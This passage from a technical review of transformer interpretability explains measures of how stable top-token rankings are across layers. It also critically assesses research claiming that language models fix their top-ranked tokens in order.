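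### A single token or the whole distribution

Some experiments follow one token instead of comparing lists. Its rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher logit. From list A to list B, the rank of token a goes from 1 to 2, and nothing else in the list affects the measurement. Medians summarize ranks better than means. If a token ranks first on nine prompts and 10,000th on the tenth, its mean rank is about 1,001 and its median rank is 1.

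Researchers often track the token that the model ranks first at its last layer. That token has to reach rank 1 by the end, so only the timing of its rise is informative.

Lists and ranks both leave out the margins. Divergences between probability distributions include them. The KL divergence, which serves as the training target for the tuned lens, gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average:

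```
m = (p + q) / 2
JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(q, m)
```

It is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, which is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Between layers 3 and 4 of the kettle example, all five tokens keep their order, so every list measure gives a perfect score. The JS divergence (in natural logarithms) is 0.125, because the probability lead of "tea" grows. By contrast, when two tokens with probabilities of 52.5 and 47.5 per cent swap probabilities, the top token changes but the divergence is only 0.00125, a hundredth as large.

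A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, and what counts as small depends on the threshold. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, define a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the JS divergence to the final distribution stays below 0.5. This threshold is lenient enough that a prediction can count as settled while its top token still differs from the final one. If a layer gives "coffee" 85 per cent and "tea" 15 per cent, and the final layer gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.39 with base-2 logarithms and 0.27 with natural ones, both below 0.5.

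### Depth stability and wording stability

With any similarity measure s, the two kinds of stability become averages. Let T(l) be the top-k list at layer l of a model with L layers. Depth stability is the mean similarity of consecutive layers' lists for one prompt:

```
depth stability = [ s(T(1), T(2)) + s(T(2), T(3)) + ... + s(T(L−1), T(L)) ] / (L − 1)
```

For wording stability, take n paraphrases of a prompt and let T_i(l) be the list for paraphrase i. The average is over all pairs of paraphrases at one layer:

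```
wording stability at layer l = mean of s(T_i(l), T_j(l)) over all pairs i < j
```

Five paraphrases give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each paraphrase appears in four of them. The uncertainty of a result therefore depends on the number of prompts and paraphrases rather than the number of pairs.

The choice of s can reverse the conclusion. For the top three tokens in the kettle example, the overlaps between consecutive layers are 1, 2/3 and 1, so the depth stability is 0.89. Tau on the shared tokens is −1, −1 and 1, which averages −0.33. Overlap is high because mostly the same tokens stay in the top three, while tau is low because their order changes.

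Wording stability has the same problem. The kettle and water prompts have an overlap of 1 at layers 2, 3 and 4, even though they end with different top tokens. Tau is 1 at layer 2 and 0.33 at layers 3 and 4.

### Why consecutive layers are not enough

A top-k list can change completely over many layers even if it changes little at each one. Suppose each layer replaces one of the original tokens in a top-10 list with a new one. The overlap between adjacent layers is always 0.9, which suggests a stable list, but after ten layers none of the original tokens remain.

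For overlap, the worst case follows from adding up the losses at each step:

```
overlap(first, last) ≥ 1 − sum of (1 − overlap) over all steps
```

With an average overlap of 0.99 over 40 steps, the first and last lists must share at least 60 per cent of their tokens. At 0.9, the formula no longer guarantees any shared tokens after ten steps. Some measures have no such guarantee, and adding up their values for each step can understate the total change. Fagin and colleagues give the example of three two-token lists, (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The pair penalties total 1 between the first two lists and 2 between the last two, but at least 4 between the first and the third. With their footrule, the sum of the steps is never less than the total change.

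Depth stability also depends on how many layers a model has. If a top-10 list changes completely once, one token at a time, the average overlap between adjacent layers is 0.95 in a model with 20 layers and 0.99 in a model with 80. The deeper model's overlap is higher only because the same change is spread over more layers, so the model isn't more stable in any useful sense.

It is therefore necessary to compare each layer with the final one as well:

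```
similarity to the final list at layer l = s(T(l), T(L))
```

In the example of steady replacement, similarity to the final layer's list stays at 0 until the last ten layers and then rises by 0.1 per layer, so the drift is obvious. But this measure can miss long periods of stability. If a model keeps one list for 30 layers and then switches to another, the similarity to the final list can be 0 throughout those 30 layers, just as it would be if the list had changed at every layer. The fragment "Krie", which held first place for fourteen layers of Ministral-3-8B, is a case of this kind. Only comparing neighbouring layers shows that the list stayed the same.

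When the top token changes for one layer and then returns, agreement between neighbouring layers falls more than agreement with the final layer. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the same model's top token was "Paris" at nine of the last ten layers and underscores at the other. That one layer causes a mismatch in two of the nine comparisons between neighbours, but in only one of the nine comparisons with the final layer.

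### When several places settle at once

Kendall's tau can also test whether the places in a ranking settle in order, with first place fixed before second and so on. The test compares the saturation layers of places 1, 2, ..., k with the sequence 1, 2, ..., k. Two places can easily settle at the same layer, and ordinary versions of tau do not count these ties as disagreements.

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, use a stricter version, in which a tie in only one of the two sequences counts as discordant:

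```
strict tau = (C − D) / (C + D),  where D includes one-sided ties
```

Suppose four places settle at layers 30, 30, 35 and 40. Five of the six pairs are in order and one is tied. Strict tau counts the tie as out of order, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau-a, a common alternative, counts the tie as zero, which gives 5/6 = 0.83.

Strict tau is a suitable test of the claim that places settle one after another, because it makes the claim harder to support. Low values are ambiguous, though, since ties lower strict tau as much as reversals do. In the kettle example, all three places settle at layer 3, so strict tau is −1, the same as if third place had settled first and first place last. For the water prompt, with saturation layers of 2, 2 and 3, strict tau is 0.33.

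Ties also move the chance level below zero. If the saturation layers are in random order, the untied pairs cancel out on average, and the expected value is minus the share of tied pairs. With a fifth of the pairs tied, the chance level is −0.2, so a strict tau of 0 is better than chance. Lioubashevski and colleagues account for this by comparing their averages, which range from 0.08 to 0.21 across four networks, with the values they get after shuffling each sequence of saturation layers.

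### Near-ties and rounding

A tie between two logits can mean that the tokens are equally likely, or that they have a true order but the measurement is too coarse to show it. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) contrasts these two readings and notes that statisticians usually adopt the second.

The rule for breaking ties can noticeably affect the similarity score. Corsi and Urbano examined search-engine rankings submitted to a research competition between 2009 and 2014 and found ties in 77 per cent of the submissions. Breaking the ties by document number inflated the similarity scores, because tied documents then appeared in the same order in both of the rankings being compared. Sorting tied tokens by vocabulary number would inflate the scores for a language model in the same way.

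The alternative is to average over all possible orders, which takes only a short formula. If a group of tied tokens occupies places t to b, each of them receives partial credit at any depth d within the group:

```
credit = (d − t + 1) / (b − t + 1)
```

Each token then adds the product of its credits in the two lists to the number of shared tokens at depth d. Suppose a and b are too close to separate in both A and B. At depth 1, each has a credit of ½ in each list, so the overlap is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 instead of 0, and the extrapolated RBO rises from 0.751 to 0.801. A second variant, which also adjusts the denominator for the ties, gives an overlap of 1 at depth 1 and an RBO of 0.851.

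Corsi and Urbano recommend the first variant when one ranking serves as a reference and the second when neither does. By that rule, the first is suited to comparisons with the final layer and the second to comparisons between paraphrases.

Ties at the end of the list also affect the overlap. If e and f were too close to separate in fifth and sixth place in A, f would get a credit of ½ in A, and the overlap at 5 would be 4.5/5 instead of 4/5. Without this correction, a negligible change in one logit can move a token across the cut-off and change the overlap by 1/k.

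Exact ties are common when a model runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 17.02 and 17.05 both become 17. Rounding can also enlarge a gap, since 17.05 becomes 17 while 17.07 becomes 17.125. Computing the logits in 32-bit numbers avoids this rounding but doesn't remove the rounding errors already in the residual stream.

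It therefore makes sense to treat two tokens as tied when the margin between them is below some threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would remove the swap between "tea" and "coffee" at layer 3 of the kettle example. The measure also needs a rule for grouping tied tokens, because a token can be tied with two others that are not tied with each other. With the same threshold, if a leads b by 0.15 and b leads c by 0.15, both pairs are tied, but a leads c by 0.3, so a and c are not.

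### Duplicate tokens

Vocabularies often have separate tokens for "tea", "Tea" and " tea" with a leading space. One word may then fill three places in a top-five list, and a swap between two of its spellings looks like a change in the prediction.

Merging the variants solves this, but the ranking then depends on how the merged words are scored. Suppose " coffee" has a probability of 0.40, " tea" 0.30 and "Tea" 0.15. Adding the variants' probabilities puts "tea" first with 0.45, while keeping only the most probable variant of each word puts "coffee" first with 0.40.

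Merging variants of a token, such as those that differ only in capitalization or a leading space, can erase real distinctions. "US" and "us" are different words, and a leading space often distinguishes the start of a new word from the continuation of the current one. Merging also does not combine translations such as "London" and 伦敦. Reporting results with and without merging shows how much of the instability comes from spelling differences.

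### Why random lists are too weak a baseline

A similarity score needs a reference point, and the obvious one is the overlap expected by chance. Two lists of k tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens share k²/V tokens on average. With k = 10 and V = 50,000, this is 0.002 tokens, or one shared token per 500 pairs of lists.

RBO has no built-in reference value, and Dragnev says in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* that this makes its results hard to interpret. For two random orderings of a large vocabulary of V tokens, the expected overlap at depth d is d/V, so the expected RBO is about 1/(V(1 − p)). With p = 0.9 and 50,000 tokens, this is 0.0002.

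When the pool is small, it is useful to compare the overlap between top lists with the overlap expected by chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines automated scores of how well features can be explained, where features are patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's internal states. The study ranked pools of roughly 250 features by these scores and divided the Jaccard similarity of the top lists by its chance value, a ratio it calls lift. Two random top-10 lists from such a pool share 0.4 features on average. Redrawing only the text examples used for scoring gave a lift close to 1 or below for three of the four scores, so their top features were no more consistent than random picks.

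With a vocabulary of 50,000, the same ratio is almost meaningless, because two top-10 lists that share a single token have a lift of about 500, and that token may well be "the" or a comma. Any readout that favours common tokens will score far above random lists, and a lens that always returned the ten most frequent tokens would have perfect depth and wording stability. The similarity between lists from unrelated prompts at the same layer is a more demanding baseline, because it includes the overlap that common tokens produce.

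## Whether the top tokens settle in order of rank

Lioubashevski and colleagues report that the top tokens settle in order of rank, with first place fixed before second and second before third. If so, anyone reading a ranking partway through the network could trust its first entry at an earlier layer than its fifth. They released the study in October 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. The main claims are the same in both versions, and the numbers below come from the earlier one.

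### What counts as settled

The saturation layer is the layer from which a place in the ranking keeps the same token to the end. Earlier work defined it only for first place, and Lioubashevski and colleagues extend it to the lower places. In their example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" takes first place for good at layer 44, "ball" takes second at layer 45 and "ribbon" takes third at layer 46. Fourth place settles at layer 47. Fifth place still changes at the last layer, and the researchers treat any place that does so as never having settled.

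The definition applies to each place in the ranking rather than to each token. If "ball" and "ribbon" swap second and third place, both places change, even though both tokens are still in the list.

Lioubashevski and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles and applied the logit lens at every layer. They looked at the top five places because fifth place was the lowest that settled before the last layer at 5 per cent or more of positions in every network they tested. Results for the lowest of these places may therefore come from a small minority of positions.

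They also kept only positions where first place settles within the first 85 per cent of the network's depth, so that enough layers remain to analyse. In GPT-2 XL, this means layer 40 or earlier. (The "toy" example would not qualify.)

### The order in text, images and speech

At each position, the researchers ranked the saturation layers from earliest to latest, then averaged these ranks for each place. In trained GPT-2 XL, the average rose with each place from first to fifth, and every increase was statistically significant. They also computed the strict version of Kendall's tau, which counts two places that settle at the same layer as out of order.

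| Network | Input | Mean strict tau | Positions with tau above 0 | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, trained | news text | 0.187 | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-2 XL, random weights | news text | 0.082 | 49% | 54% |
| ViT-L/16 | images | 0.149 | 59% | 57% |
| Whisper-large | speech | 0.210 | 64% | 61% |

The last column is an average over positions. It follows from the tau values, since strict tau equals twice the share of pairs in order, minus one.

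All four values of tau were higher than any from 1,000 rounds of randomly shuffling the saturation layers at each position. The top tokens do tend to settle in order of rank, then, but with many exceptions. In trained GPT-2 XL, about 41 per cent of pairs were tied or reversed, and at a third of positions the tied and reversed pairs together were at least as numerous as the ordered ones. The paper's title, *Looking Beyond the Top-1: Transformers Determine Top Tokens in Order*, suggests a much more regular pattern.

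ViT-L/16 is a 24-layer image classifier that ranks 1,000 image categories instead of tokens. The researchers gave it 5,000 images and read the one vector from which it makes its final prediction. Whisper-large transcribes speech, using an encoder to process the audio and a 32-layer decoder to write the text. The researchers read only the decoder. Over 5,000 recordings, the average ranks rose only as far as third place. The researchers suspect that the order breaks down because every decoder layer also takes in the encoder's output.

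### The proposed explanation

Lioubashevski and colleagues explain the order as a sequence of separate tasks. Task 1 is to determine the top-ranked token, task 2 the second-ranked token, and so on. They propose that a discrete switch flips at each saturation layer, fixing the newly settled token for the remaining layers, and the network then moves on to the next task. They think the sharp transitions they find challenge the view that each layer refines the prediction a little.

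Sharp transitions alone are weak evidence of a switch, however, because a ranked list can only change in jumps, even when the underlying scores change smoothly, as when "tea" narrowly overtook "coffee" in the kettle example. The case for a switch has to rest on the order in which the ranks settle or on evidence from the hidden states themselves.

The order in which the top tokens settle is weak evidence, because several simpler causes would also produce it. The objections in the next three subsections are arguments and idealized calculations, not experimental results.

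### How much order follows from the definition

When a new token takes first place, it usually moves up from second place, or the old leader drops to second place, or both. In either case, second place changes at the same layer, so second place can't have settled earlier than first place.

There is one exception. Suppose x leads before the layer and a leads after it:

```
before:  x, b, a
after:   a, b, x
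```

For b to stay second, a must climb from third place or lower past both b and x, and x must fall behind b, all in one layer. This happens in the kettle example between layers 1 and 2, where "the" and "coffee" swap first and third place while "tea" stays second. Second place settles before first only if the last change of leader happens this way and second place was already settled. Otherwise, first place settles before second or in the same layer.

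A simple model shows how much order this creates. Assume that only neighbours in the ranking ever swap, and let T(k) be the last layer at which places k and k+1 do so. First place has one neighbour, and every other place has two:

```
saturation layer of place 1 = T(1)
saturation layer of place k = the later of T(k−1) and T(k),  for k ≥ 2
```

Now assume that no place has priority, so that T(1), T(2) and T(3) are all different and equally likely to come in any order. The top three places then compare as follows:

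| Places compared | In order | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Without ties, a random order puts half of all pairs in order on average, so strict tau averages 0, including for longer lists. Here 5/18 of the pairs are tied, so shuffling the saturation layers gives a lower average, −0.28.

This imaginary network has no mechanism for settling places in order, yet with enough positions it would easily pass the shuffling test. The test assumes that the places are interchangeable, but under the definition they can't be, because a change in one place always forces a change in another and first place has only one neighbour.

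The 85 per cent rule adds to the problem because it requires first place to settle early but doesn't limit when the other places settle. Suppose that half of all positions pass the rule, and that the saturation layers of first and second place are independent and follow the same distribution. Among the positions that pass, second place would settle in the late half of the distribution half the time, always after first place. In the other half of cases, it would settle after first place about half the time. First place would therefore settle before second at about 75 per cent of the positions kept, purely because of how the researchers chose them.

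Excluding rank positions that still change at the last layer has the opposite effect. Many of these are probably low positions that would have settled last, so leaving them out understates the tendency to settle in order of rank.

None of this explains the whole result. In GPT-2 XL, the average settling layer kept rising through fifth place. In the neighbour model, first place settles earlier than the rest, but places 2, 3 and 4 settle at the same average layer. The 85 per cent rule has no direct effect on the order in which those three settle.

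### Larger gaps at the top

The spacing of the scores could produce the rest. In many distributions, the highest values lie further apart than the ones below them. With exponential tails, where the number of tokens above a score falls by the same factor for each extra unit of score, the expected gap has a simple form:

```
expected gap between places k and k+1 = β / k
```

Here β is the average amount by which tokens above a given high score exceed it. The k tokens above place k+1 therefore exceed its score by β on average, each independently of the others. The gap between places k and k+1 is the smallest of these k amounts, and the smallest of k independent exponential amounts with mean β has a mean of β/k, which gives the formula. If β is 1, the gaps below first, second, third and fourth place average 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The far tail of a normal distribution behaves in nearly the same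 way, so the formula should also hold approximately for a network with random weights, whose logits are roughly normal.

Suppose the layers then change the margins at random. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical change after n layers is only about √n times as large as one step. If a typical step is 0.25, it takes about 16 layers to change a margin by 1, but only 4 layers to change it by 0.5 and about 2 to change it by 0.33. Working back from the final list, the top two tokens probably last swapped about 16 layers before the end, the tokens in second and third place about 4 layers before, and those in third and fourth place about 2 layers before. The places therefore settle in order of rank even though the layers only add noise.

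The effect is similar if the steps get smaller with depth, as they can when the residual stream grows. Two tokens keep their order once the remaining steps are too small to close the gap between them, and this usually happens first for the widest gap.

The top tokens settle only loosely in order of rank because the gaps between neighbours vary from prompt to prompt. With exponential tails, the gap below first place is wider than the gap below second place only two thirds of the time. If neighbours with a narrower final gap make their last swap later, the average strict tau in the neighbour model is 0.33 for three places and about 0.35 for five.

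The measured values, from 0.08 to 0.21, lie between this 0.33 and the 0 that the model gives when no place has priority. Values for real networks should be below 0.33 even if chance is the only cause, because some swaps will happen at the same layer and create extra ties. The order in GPT-2 XL is therefore no stronger than random changes could produce.

The calculation shows that random changes could make the places settle in order, but not that they did. A trained network's layers don't add noise, and its top logits need not have exponential tails. The calculation only means that we can't conclude that something puts the places in order just because they settle that way.

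### A random-walk null

A better comparison than shuffling would keep all of these simpler causes and remove only the proposed mechanism. A random walk, in which each step is independent of the current state, can do this:

1. Take the residual stream from a middle layer at a real text position.
2. At each later layer, add the vector that the same layer added at a randomly chosen position in another text, instead of the layer's real contribution.
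3. Read the lists with the logit lens and find the saturation layers, using the same 85 per cent rule and the same treatment of unsettled places.
4. Repeat this for many positions and compare the average strict tau with that of the real runs.

The borrowed vectors are real updates, so they have realistic sizes at each depth and move related tokens together. But they have no connection to the ranking at this position. If the real tau is well above the simulated values, the layers must be responding to the current state in a way that strengthens the order. If it isn't, the order is not evidence of a switch.

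A walk built this way may end with narrower gaps than a real run, because the borrowed vectors don't combine to raise one token. This would make the simulated order too weak and the test too easy to pass. Starting from the real final vector and subtracting borrowed contributions layer by layer avoids the problem, because it preserves the final gaps exactly. If the real tau is higher than the tau from the first simulation but not the second, that would suggest that training produces the order by widening the top token's lead, without any sequence of tasks.

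### What the untrained network shows

The study's closest equivalent to such a null is GPT-2 XL with random weights. Its average ranks rose up to fourth place, and its strict tau of 0.082 was significantly above the shuffled values. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that settling in order is intrinsic to the transformer architecture.

The result fits the simpler explanations better than it fits a switch. A network with random weights has had no training that could teach it to work on one rank after another, but the definition, the selection rule and the wider gaps at the top apply to it as much as to a trained network. Some part of the architecture might still act as a switch without training. The researchers leave open which components would do this and how they would hold a settled token in place.

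Training raises the share of pairs in order from 54 to 59 per cent. A learned switch could explain the increase, but so could a larger lead for the top token or a change in the number of ties. The increase is therefore hard to interpret without gap sizes and tie counts for both networks.

Much of the settling order is there before training begins, but at least one other pattern across layers is clearly learned. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of states is spread out. In the Pythia models, effective rank was nearly the same at every layer before training, and a dip developed in the middle layers during training.

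### Reading the current task from the state

Lioubashevski and colleagues also looked for the switch directly. They trained a logistic regression classifier, which takes a learned weighted sum of a vector's entries, to identify the current task from a single state. They labelled the layers up to and including the saturation layer of first place as task 1, the layers after that through the saturation layer of second place as task 2, and so on. In the "toy" example, layers 1 to 44 belong to task 1, and layers 45, 46 and 47 belong to tasks 2, 3 and 4. Every class contained the same mix of layers, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing which layer a state came from.

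| Network | Number of tasks | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, trained | 5 | 91.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, random weights | 3 | 86.1% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 5 | 63.8% | 20.0% |
| Whisper-large | 4 | 52.7% | 25.0% |

As a control, training the classifier on random vectors with the mean and variance of each class reduced its accuracy to about chance.

The classifier's 91.4 per cent accuracy is the best evidence for the switch. The arguments about definitions and gaps predict that a state contains some information about whether first place has settled, because a token with a large lead is less likely to lose it, but they do not predict this result. The classifier uses the same weights whichever tokens are in the lead, whereas the margin between the top two tokens is calculated differently for each pair. If the accuracy is genuine, the state probably contains some general signal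 that the prediction is secure. This signal could be the proposed switch or a measure of confidence that does not control what the later layers do.

The classifier may also be getting answers right by recognizing text positions from its training data. States from neighbouring layers at one position are often very similar and usually have the same label, so a classifier trained on layer 30 of a position can use that similarity to label layer 31 correctly in the test data. Lioubashevski and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, but they do not say whether they kept all the states from one position or text in the same fold. The random vectors would not reveal this problem, because each is independent of the others.

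The result with random weights makes the concern more serious, because the classifier reached 86.1 per cent on an untrained network, which has learned no signal of security. That experiment used about 1,600 of its roughly 2,000 examples for training, and each state has 1,600 entries. A linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of that many examples, including one based on the quirks of individual positions.

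The labels also presuppose the order they are supposed to help explain. If second place settles before first, or at the same layer, there are no layers to label as task 2. The Whisper data came from layers 29 to 32, but under the 85 per cent rule first place would have settled by layer 27, leaving no task 1 states in that range. The researchers must have selected those positions differently.

Holding out whole texts would show how much of the accuracy remains. If a second classifier trained only on the margins between the top tokens and the length of the vector did equally well, the 1,600 entries would contain no evidence of a switch beyond that in the scores. The study also uses its classifier to decide when to stop computing early, which may work whether or not a switch exists.

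### Moving a settled state to another position

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to trigger the switch. They chose pairs of positions in the same text, at most 40 tokens apart, where GPT-2 XL ended up with the same top token but settled on it at least 10 layers earlier at one position than at the other. In their example, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but settles on it at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the".

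They took the state at "wanted" after layer 25 and used it as the input to layer 26 at "the". If the state contains a signal that the top-ranked token has settled, the top-ranked token at "the" should now settle at layer 26. They did this for 200 pairs from five texts, using states from the saturation layer and the five layers on either side of it for each pair.

Inserting a state from before the saturation layer almost never made the top-ranked token settle at the insertion layer, but inserting one from the saturation layer or later did so in a high percentage of cases. Lioubashevski and colleagues compare this pattern to a step function and interpret it as a switch turning on. Results were similar for 200 pairs of images in ViT-L/16 and 200 pairs of tokens in Whisper.

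Much of this result follows from the choice of which state to move. By definition, "artist" is the top token at the saturation layer and stays on top through the remaining layers. The experiment runs the state from that layer through the same remaining layers, which do almost the same calculation as before, except that they attend to a somewhat different stretch of the same text. "Artist" should therefore usually stay in first place.

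When a state comes from well before the saturation layer, the remaining layers by definition still change its top token, and they can be expected to do so after the state is moved. A step near the saturation layer is therefore expected if the layers simply process the inserted state as they did at its original position.

The researchers report almost no effect from earlier states, which does not fit the idea that the layers repeat their earlier work. If they do, a state taken one layer too early, after layer 24, would enter layer 25, which would put "artist" in first place just as it did at "wanted". A difference of one in how the researchers number the layers could account for the mismatch, or "artist" may take the lead by such a small margin that the new context is often enough to prevent it. A switch between tasks doesn't explain the result any better, since a network still on task 1 at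 layer 24 should also finish that task at layer 25.

In Whisper, the effect kept growing as the inserted states came from later layers after saturation. A growing lead would produce this, because a larger lead is more likely to hold when the context changes. An on/off switch should have its full effect immediately after saturation.

The experiment shows that a settled first place can survive a move to a different context, which the definition alone doesn't guarantee. Testing for a separate signal that fixes the top token would require moving that signal without the answer. Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that information about the current task does not depend on the context or the token. If so, it should be possible to take only the direction their classifier uses to tell task 1 from task 2 and add it to a state where first place is still changing. If this direction acts as a switch that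 fixes the top token, whichever token leads at that moment should stay in first place, even if it would otherwise have lost. If a settled token stays first only because of its lead over the others, adding the direction would have no such effect, because it does not favour any particular token.

It would also be worth running the opposite intervention, raising the logit of "artist" until its lead matches that of a settled state and transferring nothing else. If first place then settles as often as in the original experiment, the lead is sufficient, and the switch isn't needed to explain the settling.

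### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and more recent work has cited the ordering result more than it has tested it. Gupta and colleagues describe it as a "sequential lock-in process" but study what happens before first place settles. Their findings do not fit well with the idea that the model handles one task at a time. When they gave four models, including GPT-2 XL, multiple-choice questions, the answer letters generally rose to the top of the list in the first half of the network. The models settled on one of the letters later, and on Pythia-6.9B the leading letter kept changing until then. The candidates for second, third and fourth place were therefore already near the top before first place was settled.

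This does not directly contradict the ordering result, because those lower places had not settled either. But it suggests that the network narrows down a whole group of candidates together, rather than finding one token and then the next. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, which Lioubashevski and colleagues avoided because they thought it could hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because they used different readouts.

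The closest study to a replication is by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal. They had Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from 2025, answer mathematical word problems, and applied the logit lens as it produced the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. For each, they tracked the average rank of the ten tokens that scored highest in the final layer. The top token stabilized around layer 25 in all four cases, but the other nine showed "no clear pattern".

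If places settled one after another, the curves for second, third and fourth place should have levelled off in turn. But the curves show average ranks from what the researchers call a preliminary experiment, and they did not compute saturation layers or tau. An order as loose as GPT-2 XL's, with 59 per cent of pairs in order, could easily not show up in such a plot.

Their multiple-choice results allow a slightly sharper comparison because the ranking contains only four letters. First and last place each have one neighbour, so the neighbour model with no priority predicts that they will be equally steady and the middle two less so. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the top letter was steadier than all the others. The definition alone can't explain this difference, but a wider gap below the leading answer would be enough to explain it.

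## How early rankings settle in recent models

Estimates of where the top token settles range from the middle of a network to its last layer. Some of this variation comes from real differences between easy and hard predictions. Much of the rest depends on how researchers read the intermediate states, which tokens they rank and what they count as settled.

### Frequent tokens at the top of early lists

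Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and used the tuned lens to find the top token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first for more than 75 per cent of the passages. At the last layer, the figure was 33 per cent.

Later layers usually replace the token ranked first after an early layer. In Pythia-6.9B, when the top token after layer 1 was one of the ten most frequent, later layers replaced it about 80 per cent of the time. When it was outside the hundred most frequent, they replaced it almost every time. Even a blind guess of "the" is sometimes right, because "the" is often the next word, whereas a blind guess of a rare word almost never is. The difference in replacement rates therefore doesn't mean that the model is biased towards keeping common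 tokens.

Gupta and colleagues call the pattern guess-then-refine. In their account, the first layers have gathered so little context that their best prediction is a token that is common in text, and later layers replace it as context accumulates. The replacement rate is consistent with the findings of Lombardo and colleagues, who also used a trained lens and found that the final top token already ranked first after layer 1 at 20 per cent of positions.

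Gupta and colleagues ran two checks on whether the tuned lens itself produces the frequent tokens. In the first, they averaged each token's probability over many passages. The tuned lens's averages in early layers matched those of the model's final output, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. They conclude that the tuned lens does not inflate common tokens. But a lens that output the average final distribution for every passage would also pass this check, and the "guess" would then come from the lens rather than the model.

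The second check is stronger. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. But they reweighted only one token. If the rows of common tokens in W_U point in similar directions, a lens that learns to raise "of" and "and" will also raise "the". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's early advantage came entirely from its constant term c(l), so the Pythia experiment is worth repeating without that term.

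The logit lens produces very different early lists, dominated by tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure in early layers and to the large number of such tokens. It is therefore safer to conclude that the top-ranked tokens in early layers rarely stay on top than that the model starts by guessing common words.

### Easy words and hard words

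In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

The frequent-token pattern accounts for some of this gap. If "the" ranks first by default after layer 1 and is also the model's final choice, it counts as an early success even if the layers in between did nothing to select it. Measuring the last time a token enters first place, rather than the first time, gives a similar order of word types. It doesn't remove the problem, because a default that happens to be right can stay in first place from layer 1 onward.

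Factual questions are less affected by this, because their answers are mostly names. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For example, once the model has written "New", it needs less computation to predict "York". Single-token answers took about 15 layers in Pythia-6.9B and 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took about 25 in both. This difference between single-token and longer answers disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact.

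The same contrast appears in models that write out their reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tracked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as it answered a graduate-level science question. The model's predictions for words such as "and" and "is" came close to their final distribution in shallow layers, while its predictions for tokens after a plus or equals sign did so in much later layers. The answer "13" also settled in deeper layers at first, but in earlier ones when the model repeated it.

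*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, compared word types using a different rule for settling. It applied the logit lens to 2,500 sentences in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and tracked the rank of the token that came next in the text. A token settles at the first layer where its rank stays exactly the same for five consecutive layers, and a token that never does so is assigned the last layer. On average, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9, determiners and prepositions around 25, nouns and verbs around 27, and proper nouns at 27.9.

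Because the rule requires a token to keep exactly the same rank for five layers, it mostly measures how often the model is right. A token in first place can easily stay there for five layers, but a token in 4,000th place will hardly ever keep its rank, because small changes in nearby scores are enough to move it. A five-layer run has to start by layer 24, so the average of 27.9 for proper nouns means that at most about 4 per cent of them settled. Verbs, which also have a late average, did not reach first place at any layer in 81.4 per cent of cases, compared with 32.6 per cent for determiners.

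Rathi also stopped computation for each token at its settling layer and found that the prediction agreed with the full model's 95.7 per cent of the time. For most tokens, though, the settling layer was the last layer, so the predictions agreed automatically, and the procedure saved only 5.1 per cent of the computation. For conjunctions, where it saved 21.2 per cent, agreement fell to 84.6 per cent.

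### Late changes and wrong answers

*LayerLens* reports that the model's final prediction was wrong for 86.1 per cent of tokens whose rank improved sharply only in the last quarter of the network, even though the scoring accepted synonyms. (Rathi's abstract calls this improvement a drop in rank, because the rank number falls towards 1.)

The late group consists largely of hard words, because a word that the model finds easy usually ranks high before the last quarter. Errors in this group therefore don't show that late changes cause errors. The true word ranked first at some layer for 27.8 per cent of the group, but at the final layer for at most 13.9 per cent. If both figures cover the same tokens, the true word later lost first place in at least half of the cases where it had reached it.

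Rathi combined the shape of each token's path with learned weights to predict whether the model was right. The resulting score did slightly better than the final probability, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.778. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.) But computing the path requires knowing the true next word, so the score can't be used to detect errors in new text.

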